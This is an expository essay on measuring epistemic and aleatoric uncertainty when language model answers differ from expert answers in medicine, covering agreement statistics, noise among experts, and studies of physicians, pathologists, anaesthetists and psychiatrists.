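# Measuring epistemic uncertainty when a language model's answers differ from those of human experts in high-stakes work

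## What can it mean when a model and an expert give different answers?

A large language model is a program that learns patterns from a very large amount of text and uses them to answer questions. People now use these models to write drafts in medicine, law and other work where a wrong answer can do serious harm. The usual way to check a model's answer is to have an expert answer the same question and then compare the two. A difference in substance, not just wording, is a *divergence*.

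A model and an expert may give different answers because the model lacks knowledge that the expert has. Researchers call uncertainty that comes from a lack of knowledge *epistemic uncertainty*. The two can also differ for reasons unrelated to what the model knows, so a difference in answers is not enough to establish epistemic uncertainty. Most of the evidence comes from medicine. The definitions and arithmetic apply to any profession, but a rate measured among radiologists may not hold among tax lawyers.

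### One message, two replies

Consider a constructed case. A patient writes to her clinic that it has burned for two days when she passes urine, that she needs the toilet every hour, and that it feels just like the infection she had six weeks ago. She asks for something to take. A language model drafts a reply recommending a short course of an antibiotic. The doctor on duty writes something else: the patient should first bring in a sample for a urine culture, a laboratory test that grows any bacteria in the urine and shows which drugs kill them. (The clinical rules in the example are inventions and no guide to treatment.)

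The difference could come from *missing knowledge*. Suppose doctors learn in training to order a culture when symptoms return soon after treatment, because the first drug may have failed. The patient mentioned the earlier infection, but the model never learned that rule.

The difference could also come from *missing information* about this patient. The doctor may have seen in the chart that the last culture grew a bacterium resistant to the usual drug, while the model had only the message. With the chart, the model might have written the doctor's reply. In other cases, the model may have the whole record while the doctor has only thirty seconds to look at it. It is also possible that neither has been told whether the patient has a fever, and they guess differently.

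Suppose instead that the model and the doctor had the same facts and training. Under one guideline, doctors treat typical symptoms at once. Under another, they test first to slow the spread of resistance, and no authority ranks one guideline above the other. This is an *unsettled standard*. If the draft follows one guideline and the doctor follows the other, neither departs from good practice, because the profession has not decided which guideline to follow.

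Experts' answers vary even under a settled rule, which is called *expert variation*. If ten doctors at the clinic received this message, seven might ask for a culture and three might prescribe, so the patient's treatment would depend on who is on duty. The same doctor may also answer differently on a Monday morning than late on a Friday.

Or the doctor may be wrong, perhaps because she read too fast or mistook the message for another patient's. Other doctors who saw both replies would then choose the model's.

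All of these explanations can produce the same two answers, so the clinic cannot tell from the answers alone which explanation applies. It should still respond differently to each, because more training might supply missing knowledge but would not help with a chart that the model cannot open. An unsettled standard and expert variation are the hardest to tell apart, since both appear as a split panel. When the standard is unsettled, doctors on each side can point to a rule and would probably give the same answer next week, whereas expert variation comes from doctors applying one settled rule differently. Real cases will often involve both.

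### Where the line between the two uncertainties falls

Statisticians have long divided uncertainty into two kinds, epistemic and aleatoric, and much later work refers to the introduction by Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, and more knowledge could reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty (from *alea*, Latin for dice) is the spread of answers that remains even if the model has all the relevant information. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) illustrates it with a fair coin, for which no further data would improve on a prediction of 50% heads. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2025) compares two medical questions. A perfect model would always answer insulin when asked which hormone a person with type 1 diabetes lacks, but it would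 still spread its answers over metformin, sulfonylureas and others when asked which medication to take for type 2 diabetes, because several are correct.

In the urinary case, missing knowledge is epistemic. Expert variation is aleatoric for the model, because even a model trained on everything ever written about urinary infections could not predict which doctor would be on duty. An unsettled standard is also aleatoric for the model, but it is epistemic for the profession, which could settle the matter by running a trial. Anyone who uses these terms therefore has to say whose knowledge they mean; unless otherwise stated, it is the model's. Expert error is a fault in the *reference answer*, the answer used to score the model, so it is neither epistemic nor aleatoric, but it affects the score exactly as a fault in the model would.

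Whether missing information counts as aleatoric or epistemic uncertainty depends on what more the model is allowed to find out. If the clinic's software allows one draft from the message alone, the contents of the chart are as unpredictable as the coin toss. If the model can open the chart or question the patient, the same uncertainty becomes reducible. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2025) makes this point about the coin too. Someone who knew its full physical state could predict the toss better than chance, so the toss is aleatoric only for an analysis that leaves the physics out. The paper defines epistemic uncertainty as whatever the available experiments could reduce, and it counts a clarifying question as an experiment. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) makes the point statistically,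 with two classes that overlap on one feature but may separate once the analyst adds a second.

### Agreement beyond chance

To know how far its doctors differ among themselves, a clinic needs a measure of *inter-rater agreement*. The raw percentage is a poor one, because people who answer at random also agree some of the time. Suppose two doctors read the same 100 messages and each asks for a culture in 70 of them. If their choices had nothing to do with each other, they would still agree on about 58: 49 where both ask for a culture (0.7 × 0.7) and 9 where both prescribe (0.3 × 0.3). Cohen's kappa takes this out:

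κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two doctors agree on 80 messages, kappa is (0.80 − 0.58) / 0.42, or about 0.52, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Verbal labels such as "moderate" and "substantial" come from a 1977 paper by Landis and Koch, which medical work such as *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) still cites. These labels are hard to interpret because kappa depends on the mix of cases. Suppose each doctor asks for a culture in 95 messages out of 100 and they agree on 94. They would agree on about 90.5 by chance, so kappa drops to 0.37 even though they agree more often than before.

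For scores on a scale, such as urgency from 0 to 10, researchers usually report an intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between cases rather than from the raters or noise. An ICC of 0.75 means that three quarters of the variation comes from differences between patients. The ICC falls when the patients are more alike, even if the raters are just as careful. It is higher for a panel's average than for a single rater. If the single-rater ICC is 0.5, the ICC for the average of five raters is 0.83. Neither kappa nor the ICC shows who is right, because two doctors who learned from the same outdated textbook can reach a kappa of 1 and both be wrong.

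### A panel split 70 to 30

The two kinds of uncertainty can be put into one equation. Let p\* stand for the true distribution of answers to the patient's message, and p for the distribution of the model's answers if it drafts the reply many times, with drafts of the same meaning counted together. Tomov and colleagues define total uncertainty as the cross-entropy between the two, which splits exactly:

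CE(p\*, p) = H(p\*) + KL(p\* ‖ p)

−Σ p\*(y) ln p(y) = −Σ p\*(y) ln p\*(y) + Σ p\*(y) ln [p\*(y) / p(y)]

If a model gives an answer probability q, that answer carries a "surprise" of −ln q, measured in nats. The cross-entropy is the average surprise when answers arrive at their true rates. The entropy H(p\*) is the part that even a perfect model would face, so it is the aleatoric term. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(p\* ‖ p) is the epistemic term, the extra surprise from using the model's probabilities in place of the true ones. It is zero only when the two distributions match. Calculating the epistemic term requires a source for p\* other than the model, because Tomov and colleagues prove that nothing computed from p alone can recover this term when a question may have several right answers.

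Suppose 70% of a panel of doctors would ask for a culture and 30% would prescribe an antibiotic. If we treat that split as p\*, its entropy is 0.61 nats. A model that writes the culture reply in 70% of its drafts and the antibiotic reply in 30% matches the panel exactly, so its epistemic uncertainty is zero. Yet one of its drafts will differ from a randomly chosen doctor's reply 42% of the time (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7), which is as often as two randomly chosen doctors differ from each other.

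| Model's drafts (culture / antibiotic) | Differs from one random doctor | KL(p\* ‖ p), nats |
|---|---|---|
| 70 / 30 | 42% | 0 |
| 50 / 50 | 50% | 0.08 |
| 95 / 5 | 32% | 0.32 |
| 100 / 0 | 30% | infinite |

A clinic that chose the model with the lowest divergence rate would choose an overconfident one. A model that always gives the majority answer diverges least often, but it misrepresents the panel worst, because it gives no probability to a reply that three in ten doctors would write. The 95-to-5 model also diverges less often than the model that matches the panel exactly, but its KL adds 0.32 nats to the panel's own entropy of 0.61 nats, an increase of more than half.

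A model can also diverge in 42% of cases, like the perfect match above, when every doctor gives the same answer and the model gives that answer 58% of the time. The aleatoric term is then zero, and the whole 0.54 nats is epistemic. A raw divergence rate therefore does not measure missing knowledge.

Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, model an expert as choosing the majority answer with a probability equal to the majority's share. They tested this by comparing three radiologists' readings of chest X-rays with the majority label from five others. When only three of the five agreed, the tested radiologists' accuracy averaged 0.63, close to the predicted 0.6. When the five were nearly unanimous, it was 0.95. The same radiologists produced both scores, so the 0.63 doesn't show that they lacked skill.

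The KL column measures how the model answers, which is not quite the same as what it has learned. A model tuned to give the most common reply would score infinity, though it might report the 70-to-30 split correctly if asked. The column also depends on the choice of a logarithmic loss. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) shows that whatever loss suits the decision can be split in the same way, into the spread of the reference answers plus the model's excess loss. With squared error, the always-culture model has an excess of 0.09 against a spread of 0.21. If only the single reply the clinic sends matters, the excess is zero for the 70-to-30, 95-to-5 and 100-to-0 models, because they all choose the culture. The overconfidence starts to matter when someone uses the 95% to decide that no doctor needs to read the draft.

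### Is the panel's split the truth?

The example treated the panel's split as p\*, and much medical work does the same with little argument. *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* (2025) treats variation among clinical annotators as ambiguity intrinsic to the case. Khalin, Zaychenkova and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing the Reliability of Medical AI through Expert-guided Uncertainty Modeling*, likewise take inconsistent expert labels as directly reflecting irreducible ambiguity. They trained one set of networks on a dataset's ordinary labels and fine-tuned a second set on the experts' votes, then drew the epistemic estimate from the first and the aleatoric estimate from the second. On four medical tasks, the combination improved the quality of the uncertainty estimates by 7% to 50% over the next best method. This is good evidence that experts' votes help identify cases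 that need a second look, but it doesn't show whether the experts' disagreement could have been reduced.

Often something could resolve the doctors' disagreement. Suppose the three doctors in ten who prescribed had overlooked the patient's remark about her earlier infection, and would change their minds on rereading it. Then p\* is 100 to 0. The 70-to-30 model, which previously had no epistemic uncertainty, now has 0.36 nats, and the 95-to-5 model has only 0.05. The models' ranking reverses even though their drafts are the same. Sampling adds a more ordinary problem. If seven doctors out of ten ask for a culture, the share among all comparable doctors could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 89%.

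The alternatives also have problems. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026), which uses the reading of bone marrow samples as its example, calls the "ground truth" of medical datasets a contingent social artefact. It argues that a model trained on one annotator's labels learns that person's version of the standard, and that a majority vote suppresses the disagreement. Adding an adjudicator does not solve this either, if Elangovan and colleagues are right that the adjudicator's label is one more expert opinion, which might change with a different adjudicator.

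Tomov and colleagues estimate p\* without experts, using how often English Wikipedia supports each candidate answer. They reason that an ideally trained model would reproduce its training text, and that outside annotators may depart from it. This is defensible for testing uncertainty measures on general-knowledge questions, but wrong for clinical decisions, because how often people write about a drug is not how often a doctor should choose it. A panel of experts comes closer to showing what competent doctors would do. But even a unanimous panel can be wrong about what would have been best for the patient, and a later outcome may be the better reference for that question.

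### The dispute over the two-way division

Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) argue in *Position* that the division between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is unfit for language models. They list seven schools of thought on what the two terms mean and show that these contradict one another even in toy examples. In a clinical version of one of their examples, a model has narrowed things down to two possibilities, that every doctor would ask for a culture or that none would. Its epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if the term means the degree to which the remaining hypotheses disagree, but near its minimum if the term means the number of hypotheses that remain.

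They also cite experiments by Mucsányi and colleagues (2024) in which estimates of reducible and irreducible uncertainty had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999, although they were meant to capture different things. And they argue that the distinction breaks down entirely in conversation. A chatbot can't reduce its uncertainty about what the chart contains at the moment it writes, but it can do so by asking a question. They adopt the conclusion of the engineers Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) that the labels only indicate which uncertainties a modeller intends to reduce.

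*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves that no classification can satisfy both the field's standard definition of epistemic uncertainty and its standard measure. The definition is uncertainty that more training data removes, and the measure is the mutual information between the unknown fact and the answer. Suppose the right reply depends on how common drug resistance is in the patient's town, and the model's training text carries no information about that town. More text of the same kind will never help, but one call to the local laboratory settles the question. This uncertainty is epistemic under the measure but not under the definition. Young proposes dividing epistemic uncertainty into a part that more of the same data removes and a part that only a different source of data removes.

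Later work on language models has taken several approaches. Taparia, Senanayake and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs*, accept the criticism and replace the two kinds of uncertainty with three sources, each with a remedy: a clarifying question for ambiguous input, retrieval or more data for knowledge gaps, and different sampling settings for randomness in how the model picks its words. On a set of trivia questions, however, their score for knowledge gaps predicted wrong answers no better than chance in both models they tried it on. Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Origins of Stochasticity*, prefer four sources. *A Formal Framework for Uncertainty Analysis of Text Generation* (2026) drops the distinction between the two kinds because it is often unclear and is irrelevant to many applications. The terms are also now used loosely. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty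 Explicitly* (2026) labels confident errors "epistemic" and hedged ones "aleatoric", so an open admission of ignorance counts as aleatoric.

The best argument for keeping the division is practical. An ambiguous question calls for clarification, while missing knowledge calls for hedging, a tool or a better model. Nahum, Nayman and colleagues (2026) keep the division for this reason in *From Answers to Interpretations*. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) cites Kirchhof and colleagues and keeps it for much the same reason. Nahum and colleagues also show how easily ambiguity and missing knowledge can distort estimates of each other in practice. A model that knows too little to tell two readings of a question apart may give the same answer to both, and a method that uses the answers to detect ambiguity will then miss it.

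I think this argument holds despite the criticism, because it depends only on a difference in remedies, not on a fixed boundary. Kirchhof and colleagues themselves grant that the terms remain useful if authors state what they mean by them and what they want the estimate for. For the urinary message, that means stating whose answers make up p\* and whether the model may open the chart or question the patient before it writes.

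## How much do experts disagree with one another and with themselves?

Suppose a model's drafts differ from the doctors' replies in a quarter of cases. To judge whether that is a bad result, a clinic needs to know how often two of its doctors would answer the same message differently, and how often one doctor would answer it differently a few months later. Researchers have measured both rates, which depend heavily on the kind of case.

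### Three kinds of noise

In their 2021 book *Noise*, Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein popularized the term "noise" for unwanted variability in judgments that ought to be identical. *Precision in the Face of Noise* (Wahid, Fuller and Fuentes, 2024) describes its three parts for cancer specialists. *Level noise* arises because some experts are stricter than others across all cases. *Pattern noise* arises because experts respond differently to particular cases. For example, one doctor may worry more than her colleagues about elderly patients and less about pregnant ones. *Occasion noise* is the change in one expert's judgment from one time to another, for instance because of tiredness or time pressure.

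Suppose three doctors score the urgency of the same three messages from 0 to 10 (the numbers are inventions):

| | Message 1 | Message 2 | Message 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor A | 3 | 3 | 6 | 4 |
| Doctor B | 2 | 5 | 8 | 5 |
| Doctor C | 4 | 7 | 7 | 6 |

Doctor C's average is two points above Doctor A's, which is level noise. If that were the only difference between the doctors, they would come in the same order on every message. But Doctor B gives the lowest score to the first message and the highest to the third, which is pattern noise. The variance of the three scores for a message, averaged over the messages, is 1.33. The variance of the doctors' averages accounts for 0.67 of this and the pattern for the other 0.67. In general:

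system noise² = level noise² + pattern noise²

System noise here is the standard deviation of different experts' judgments of one case. Occasion noise is part of the pattern term, and nobody can separate it from the rest of that term when each doctor scores each message only once. Doctor B's 8 may come from a settled view about such messages or from a bad night's sleep. If poor sleep was the cause, she would not give the same score again, which matters to anyone using her scores as the reference for evaluating a model.

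Calling the variation "noise" implies that it is a fault. In an interview with Sperling-Magro and Fusaro, *Sounding the alarm on system noise*, Sibony gave the example of two doctors who diagnose the same patient differently, so at least one of them must be wrong. But two doctors can also choose different treatments that are both acceptable, so a high noise figure doesn't by itself show that anyone made a mistake.

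### Underwriters, analysts and judges

The best-known measurement outside medicine comes from an insurance company. As Kahneman explained in Conversable Economist's *Bias has been overestimated at the expense of noise* (2019), the company wrote realistic cases like those its specialists handled every day, such as insuring financial firms against fraud. About 50 underwriters read a case and set a premium. Noise was measured as the difference between two randomly chosen underwriters' premiums, divided by the average of the two.

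The median difference between the company's underwriters was 55%, according to a passage from the book quoted on the economics website Econlib. The company's executives had expected about 10%, which was also the median guess of 828 executives from various industries. If one underwriter asked for $10,000, another might ask for $17,600, while the executives expected roughly $11,000. Strategy+business' *How noisy is your company* reports a median difference of 43% among the company's claims adjusters, who decide how much to pay out.

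Kahneman told Frueh (2022), in *Try to design an approach to making a judgment*, that the company had been completely unaware of the problem. He also pointed out that underwriters never learn whether a premium was right, yet they become more confident with experience. He thinks this is because they begin to agree with their own earlier decisions. If he is right, an expert's confidence is weak evidence of the quality of a reference answer in any field where the expert gets no feedback.

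Figures from finance and law are of similar size. When an investment firm gave its analysts the same accounts for one company, any two valuations differed by 44% on average, as Sibony told Sperling-Magro and Fusaro. In a study of criminal sentences that averaged seven years, two randomly chosen judges differed by 3.5 years, according to Next Big Idea Club's *Noise*. All of these comparisons mix the three kinds of noise, because they compare one person's judgment with another's. They also measure differences in money or years, which can't be converted into the rate at which two lawyers would give a client different advice. They are good evidence that experts' judgments vary a great deal in professions outside medicine, but they give little indication of how often a model should be expected to diverge from experts there.

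### Sixty thousand grades from 186 physicians

Medicine has more detailed evidence, some of it from work on language models. HealthBench is OpenAI's test of how well models answer health questions. Physicians read a conversation and a model's reply, then mark whether the reply meets a written criterion, such as referring an emergency or asking for missing context. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, published in February 2026, Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 of these marks by 186 physicians. The marks covered 29,511 cases, each combining one conversation, one reply and one criterion.

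The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases. They marked the criterion as met 77% of the time, so two physicians marking at random at that rate would disagree on about 35%. Kappa is therefore roughly 0.36.

Borgohain and Mariathas then fitted a statistical model to the marks, with one term for the physician and one for the criterion. The physician accounted for 2.4% of the variance and the criterion for 15.8%, and the remaining 81.8% was unexplained.

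The 2.4% is level noise, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 6.6 percentage points in how often different physicians mark a criterion as met. Differences in how strictly physicians grade therefore explain very little of the disagreement. Removing the votes of the seven most unusual physicians lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points.

However, a small level term doesn't mean that the physicians were equally good, because a careless grader who is too harsh as often as too lenient adds nothing to it. *The logic of medical reasoning* cites an estimate that differences in skill explain 44% of the variation in decisions about pneumonia, although that percentage and the 2.4% are shares of different things.

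Borgohain and Mariathas treat the 81.8% residual as pattern and occasion noise, which overstates the disagreement. Their statistical model has no term for the case itself, so the residual also includes differences between replies that clearly meet a criterion and replies that clearly fail it, even when both physicians agree about them. The disagreement rate allows a rough correction, because when marks can only be 0 or 1, the variance within a case is half the rate at which two graders differ. That is about 0.11 out of a total variance of 0.18, or 62%. Subtracting the physicians' 2.4% (level noise) leaves about 60% for pattern and occasion noise together, and about 22% for differences between replies that the graders agreed on. Pattern and occasion noise are still about 25 times as large as level noise.

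Borgohain and Mariathas had little success in predicting which cases would divide the physicians. No two medical specialties differed significantly in their level of disagreement across 300 pairwise comparisons. A predictor that used features such as the length of the reply and the wording of the criterion scored 0.58, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Predictors that used a numerical representation of the whole text scored no better than chance. Earlier researchers had reached 0.78 on retinal photographs of diabetic patients, so disagreement may be easier to predict in standardised image reading than in open-ended questions.

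### Missing information and uncertain medicine

Borgohain and Mariathas compared causes of disagreement in 8,526 cases, the part of the dataset where physicians had separately labelled the kind of uncertainty in each conversation. Graders disagreed on 28.0% of cases where information was missing or the phrasing was ambiguous, 13.4% where only the medicine was uncertain, and 13.2% where neither problem was present. Missing information or ambiguous phrasing multiplied the odds of disagreement by 2.55, while medical uncertainty had no detectable effect.

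The second result is surprising, since an unsettled standard ought to split a panel. It may be because the physicians were grading someone else's answer, not writing their own. Two doctors who would treat a patient differently can still agree that a reply should admit that the evidence is weak. Doctors who would write nearly identical replies can also disagree on whether another reply is complete enough. The 22.5% figure is therefore not an estimate of how often two doctors would answer a patient differently.

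The finding that physicians disagree more when information is missing fits with common sense, but the comparison behind it is weaker than it looks. The odds ratio of 2.55 comes from the raw percentages and isn't adjusted for which criteria the physicians were applying. The disagreement rate was 30.0% for criteria about seeking context and 19.2% for those about hedging. If conversations with missing information more often came with the contentious criteria, the criteria would account for some of the gap. The labels also explain only about 3.4% of the variation in disagreement, no more than the criteria explain. A second set of labels does show the same pattern, with disagreement at 35.3% where the context was insufficient and 25.8% where it was sufficient.

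The dataset limits how precisely we can explain these disagreements. Exactly two physicians graded 94.1% of the cases, so nearly every dispute is one against one, with no majority. No physician graded the same case twice, so we can't tell whether the disputes come from lasting differences of view or from momentary judgments.

Other grading studies report even lower agreement. Gerhardinger, Straub and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential Role of Large Language Models in Assisting Patients*, had eight clinicians rate chatbots' answers to 15 common questions about emergency care. The intraclass correlations (ICCs) ran from −0.180 for clarity to 0.054 for length and detail, so the clinicians' ratings were almost useless for telling one question's answers from another's. Yet 79% of the ratings for clarity were favourable. An ICC falls when the items rated are alike, so it can be near zero even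 when raters broadly approve of what they read.

### The same pathologist, nine months later

Unlike HealthBench, pathology can provide data on how often experts agree with themselves, because the same person can read the same slide again. In the first stage of one project, 115 pathologists in eight US states each read 60 breast biopsies, one slide per case. Their diagnoses matched those of a panel of three specialists on 75.3% of readings overall but on only 48% for atypia, as *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* also notes. Atypia means abnormal cells that are not cancer but raise the risk of it. For invasive cancer, 96% of readings matched the panel's diagnosis. When the three specialists first read the slides separately, all three agreed on 75% of them.

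At least nine months later, 49 pathologists read their slides again.

| Diagnosis | Same pathologist, two readings | Two different pathologists |
|---|---|---|
| Invasive cancer | 92% | 89% |
| Ductal carcinoma in situ (cancer cells still confined to the milk ducts) | 84% | 79% |
| Atypia | 53% | 43% |
| Benign without atypia | 84% | 77% |

Two pathologists disagree on 57% of atypia readings, and a pathologist who reads the same case twice disagrees with herself on 47%. If pathologists had no lasting differences in standards, the two rates would be equal, so about four fifths of the disagreement over atypia (47 out of 57) would remain even if they all applied the same standard. For the other three diagnoses, that share is between 70% and 76%.

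Some of this variation may not be momentary, since a pathologist's standards can drift over nine months, and we can't distinguish drift from fatigue using the second reading. Still, the share is large. Borgohain and Mariathas suggest, based on the 53% figure, that occasion noise could make up 20% to 40% of their unexplained variance. The comparison between the two columns suggests it could make up more, if grading text is similar to reading slides.

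A model that disagreed with a pathologist on 47% of atypia slides would disagree with her no more often than she disagrees with herself when she rereads them, but the same rate on invasive cancer slides would be a serious failure.

Average agreement across all diagnoses hides the low agreement on atypia, and it depends on the mix of slides. The test included far more atypia than pathologists normally see. *Some Diagnostic Variability in Interpreting Breast Biopsy Slides*, in The ASCO Post, reports an estimate that in ordinary practice a specialist panel would confirm 92.3% of diagnoses made from a single slide, but only about 38% of atypia diagnoses. The same pathologists could show 75% or 92% agreement, depending on which slides their hospital chose.

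Surgeons are also inconsistent, at least on difficult cases. *Noise is an underrecognized problem in medical decision making* (Dlugos, Mazwi and colleagues, 2025) summarises a survey by Rutkow and colleagues that gave surgeons the same cases at different times. In 12 of the 19 test cases, at least a fifth of the answers changed. Agreement between surgeons exceeded 90% in only five of the test cases, but exceeded 95% in eight of the nine control cases. Such repeated measurements are rare. Dlugos and colleagues found only 14 studies of noise in medical decisions that met their criteria, and only three of those showed occasion noise, which is variation in the same person's judgments of the same case at different times.

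### Do models diverge where clinicians do?

If experts disagree mainly on borderline cases, a model that knows what they know should differ from them mainly on those cases too. In *Artificial Intelligence for American Society of Anesthesiologists Physical Status Classification*, Soerensen, Froeslev-Friis and colleagues (2026) tested this on a scale that anaesthetists use to describe a patient's health before surgery. Higher classes mean more serious disease, and the letter E marks an emergency. In late 2025, 228 anaesthetists from Denmark, England and India classified 20 short written cases, and their most common choice for each case served as the reference answer. In January 2026, four models (ChatGPT-5.2 Plus, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude 4 Sonnet and Perplexity AI Pro) classified each case nine times.

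Going by each model's usual answer, the models departed from the anaesthetists' most common class in 10 of 80 comparisons:

| Share of anaesthetists choosing the most common class | Cases | Departures by the four models |
|---|---|---|
| 70% or more | 5 | 0 of 20 |
| 55–69% | 9 | 4 of 36 |
| Under 55% | 6 | 6 of 24 |

Soerensen and colleagues infer that the divergence mainly reflects ambiguity in the cases rather than gross errors by the models. The answers offer some support for this. In all ten departures, the models chose the anaesthetists' second most common answer, which between 28% and 41% of them had chosen. A model making gross errors would sometimes have picked a class that hardly any anaesthetist chose.

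Although a split panel shows that a case is difficult, one of the answers may still be wrong, because hard cases produce errors as well as legitimate differences of opinion. The anaesthetists did not have the official examples for each class, which earlier studies found make classification more consistent. Some of the 28% to 41% may have misapplied the scale, and the models may have made the same mistake.

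The split among experts is also a weak guide to where the models diverged. In four cases the most common class had only 49% to 51% support, yet it was the usual answer of all four models. All ten departures came from four other cases, with up to three models making the same choice, so they amount to far fewer than ten independent pieces of evidence. In one of these cases, the three departing models chose the right class by the anaesthetists' standard but left off the emergency mark, E. The instructions told the models to reply only in letters and also used E for "requires physical examination". This may have caused the omission, although all four models marked another case as an emergency.

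The clear cases, where a different answer is most likely to be an error, are too few to settle the question. A model that gets five out of five could still have a true success rate as low as 48%, according to the study's confidence interval. The published counts for Perplexity also conflict. Its listed answers match the reference in 18 cases, but the study reports a total of 15 and places one of the misses on a clear case. If the lower total is correct, the pattern is less consistent than it appears in the table.

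Soerensen and colleagues are also reassured that the models repeated their unusual answers from run to run, which they read as a sign of a stable interpretation. But a model that has learned a rule wrongly will apply it wrongly every time, so the repeated answers could still be mistakes. The evidence is enough to reject the idea that the models were guessing or had no grasp of the scale, but they may still have been wrong in the ten departures. A better test would be to give the anaesthetists the official examples and ask them again. If the minority then moved to the majority's class, the models that had chosen the minority's class were probably wrong.

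Missing information may also have contributed to the disagreement. In the case with the weakest consensus, 49% of the anaesthetists chose the most common class and 47% asked for more information. Claude chose that class in all nine runs and never asked for more information in this or any other case. It therefore counts as agreeing with the experts, even though nearly half of them wanted to know more before relying on their answer.

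## When does disagreement mean that the standard of good practice is unsettled?

Experts may disagree because they vary from case to case in how they apply a shared standard, or because the standard is unsettled. A single case can't distinguish the two, since both can produce the same split, but a series of cases can. Suppose ten doctors at the clinic each answer 20 messages like the one about the returning urinary infection, and on every message seven ask for a culture and three prescribe an antibiotic. If the doctors share a standard but vary in how they apply it, the three who prescribe will change from message to message, and nearly every doctor will prescribe between two and ten times. If the doctors follow two different guidelines, the same three will prescribe all 20 times.

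Disagreement in a consistent direction is a sign that the standard is unsettled, though a doctor who is more cautious than her colleagues will also lean the same way every time. The evidence is stronger if the disagreement persists after training, because doctors who had only misunderstood the question should move closer together once someone explains it. It is also stronger if each side gives coherent reasons, especially if those reasons predict how a doctor will answer the next case. But training can be too short, and people can find reasons afterwards for a careless choice, so none of these signs is enough alone.

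### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) reports all of these signs in psychiatry. Four language models wrote 360 replies to invented messages about suicidal thoughts, psychosis, eating disorders and other problems. Three certified psychiatrists scored every reply on eight factors, from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), without knowing which model had written it. They first spent 90 minutes reviewing the scales, scoring practice replies and discussing their differences.

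They still agreed poorly, with single-rater ICCs from 0.087 to 0.295. Agreement was lowest on boundaries, meaning how clearly a reply states a chatbot's limits and advises professional help when the user needs it.

| Factor (5 is best) | A's average | B's average | C's average | ICC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 | 0.087 |
| Likelihood of harm | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 | 0.161 |
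| Severity of harm | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 | 0.186 |
| Empathy | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 | 0.204 |
| Active listening | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 | 0.295 |
| All eight factors | 4.19 | 3.76 | 3.64 | 0.269 |

The differences had a clear direction. Psychiatrist A scored higher than C in 52% of comparisons and lower in 15%. On boundaries, A's average was 1.69 points higher than C's. C gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2, including 163 of the 170 that A gave a 4.

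In interviews after the scoring, each psychiatrist described a different outlook. Psychiatrist A asked first whether a reply could hurt someone, and was satisfied with most replies that could not. B asked whether the person would go on to seek help, and so counted a safe but cold reply as a failure. C looked for attention to the user's culture and stage of development, and gave high marks for boundaries only to replies with an explicit reminder. Jafari and colleagues conclude that the three hold incompatible clinical philosophies, and that neither longer training nor a larger panel would remove the disagreement.

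The psychiatrists also disagreed widely on the most dangerous topics. Their scores differed from the mean by an average of 0.598 points for replies about suicidal thoughts and 0.566 for self-harm, compared with 0.461 for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Jafari and colleagues write that suicide and self-harm produced more divergence than any other category, but in their own figures, hallucinations produced marginally more, at 0.602. The gap between suicide and ADHD is unlikely to be due to chance (95% interval 0.024 to 0.256), though it is small on a 5-point scale.

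### How much can three people show?

The scores for boundaries are good evidence that C was following a different rule from A, because the gap between them persisted across 360 replies, which a temporary lapse in judgment would not explain. Nobody scored a reply twice, so we can't tell from the data how much of the disagreement was momentary.

It is less clear that the rule was a standard of care. On the boundaries scale, a 2 means the reply has no disclaimer and oversteps into diagnosis or treatment. A 4 means it states its role clearly and recommends professional care. A reply with no disclaimer that sensibly tells the user to see a doctor fits neither description. C may have given such replies a 2 for the missing disclaimer while A gave them a 4 for the good advice. In that case, they disagreed at least partly about how to read the scale. The 90 minutes of training, which covered eight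 factors, may have been too short to reveal this.

Some of the supporting evidence is also weaker than it looks. Krippendorff's alpha, another measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was −0.203 for boundaries. It fell below zero because the three psychiatrists used different parts of the scale, even though they ranked the replies in a very slightly similar order. Jafari and colleagues take the negative value to mean that when one psychiatrist scored a reply high, the others scored it low, but the positive ICC for the same scores rules that out as a general pattern.

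Jafari and colleagues also read the harm scores backwards. A 5 for severity means no foreseeable harm, so C, whose harm scores were the highest, saw the least danger in the replies. They describe C as seeing the most danger and treat this as part of one demanding outlook. C could reasonably find the replies harmless but still inadequate, which is a different outlook from the one they describe. B, who put engagement first, was stricter on harm than A, who put safety first, and C. The low ICCs for harm are also partly due to the similarity of the replies, since all three psychiatrists rated most of them as fairly safe.

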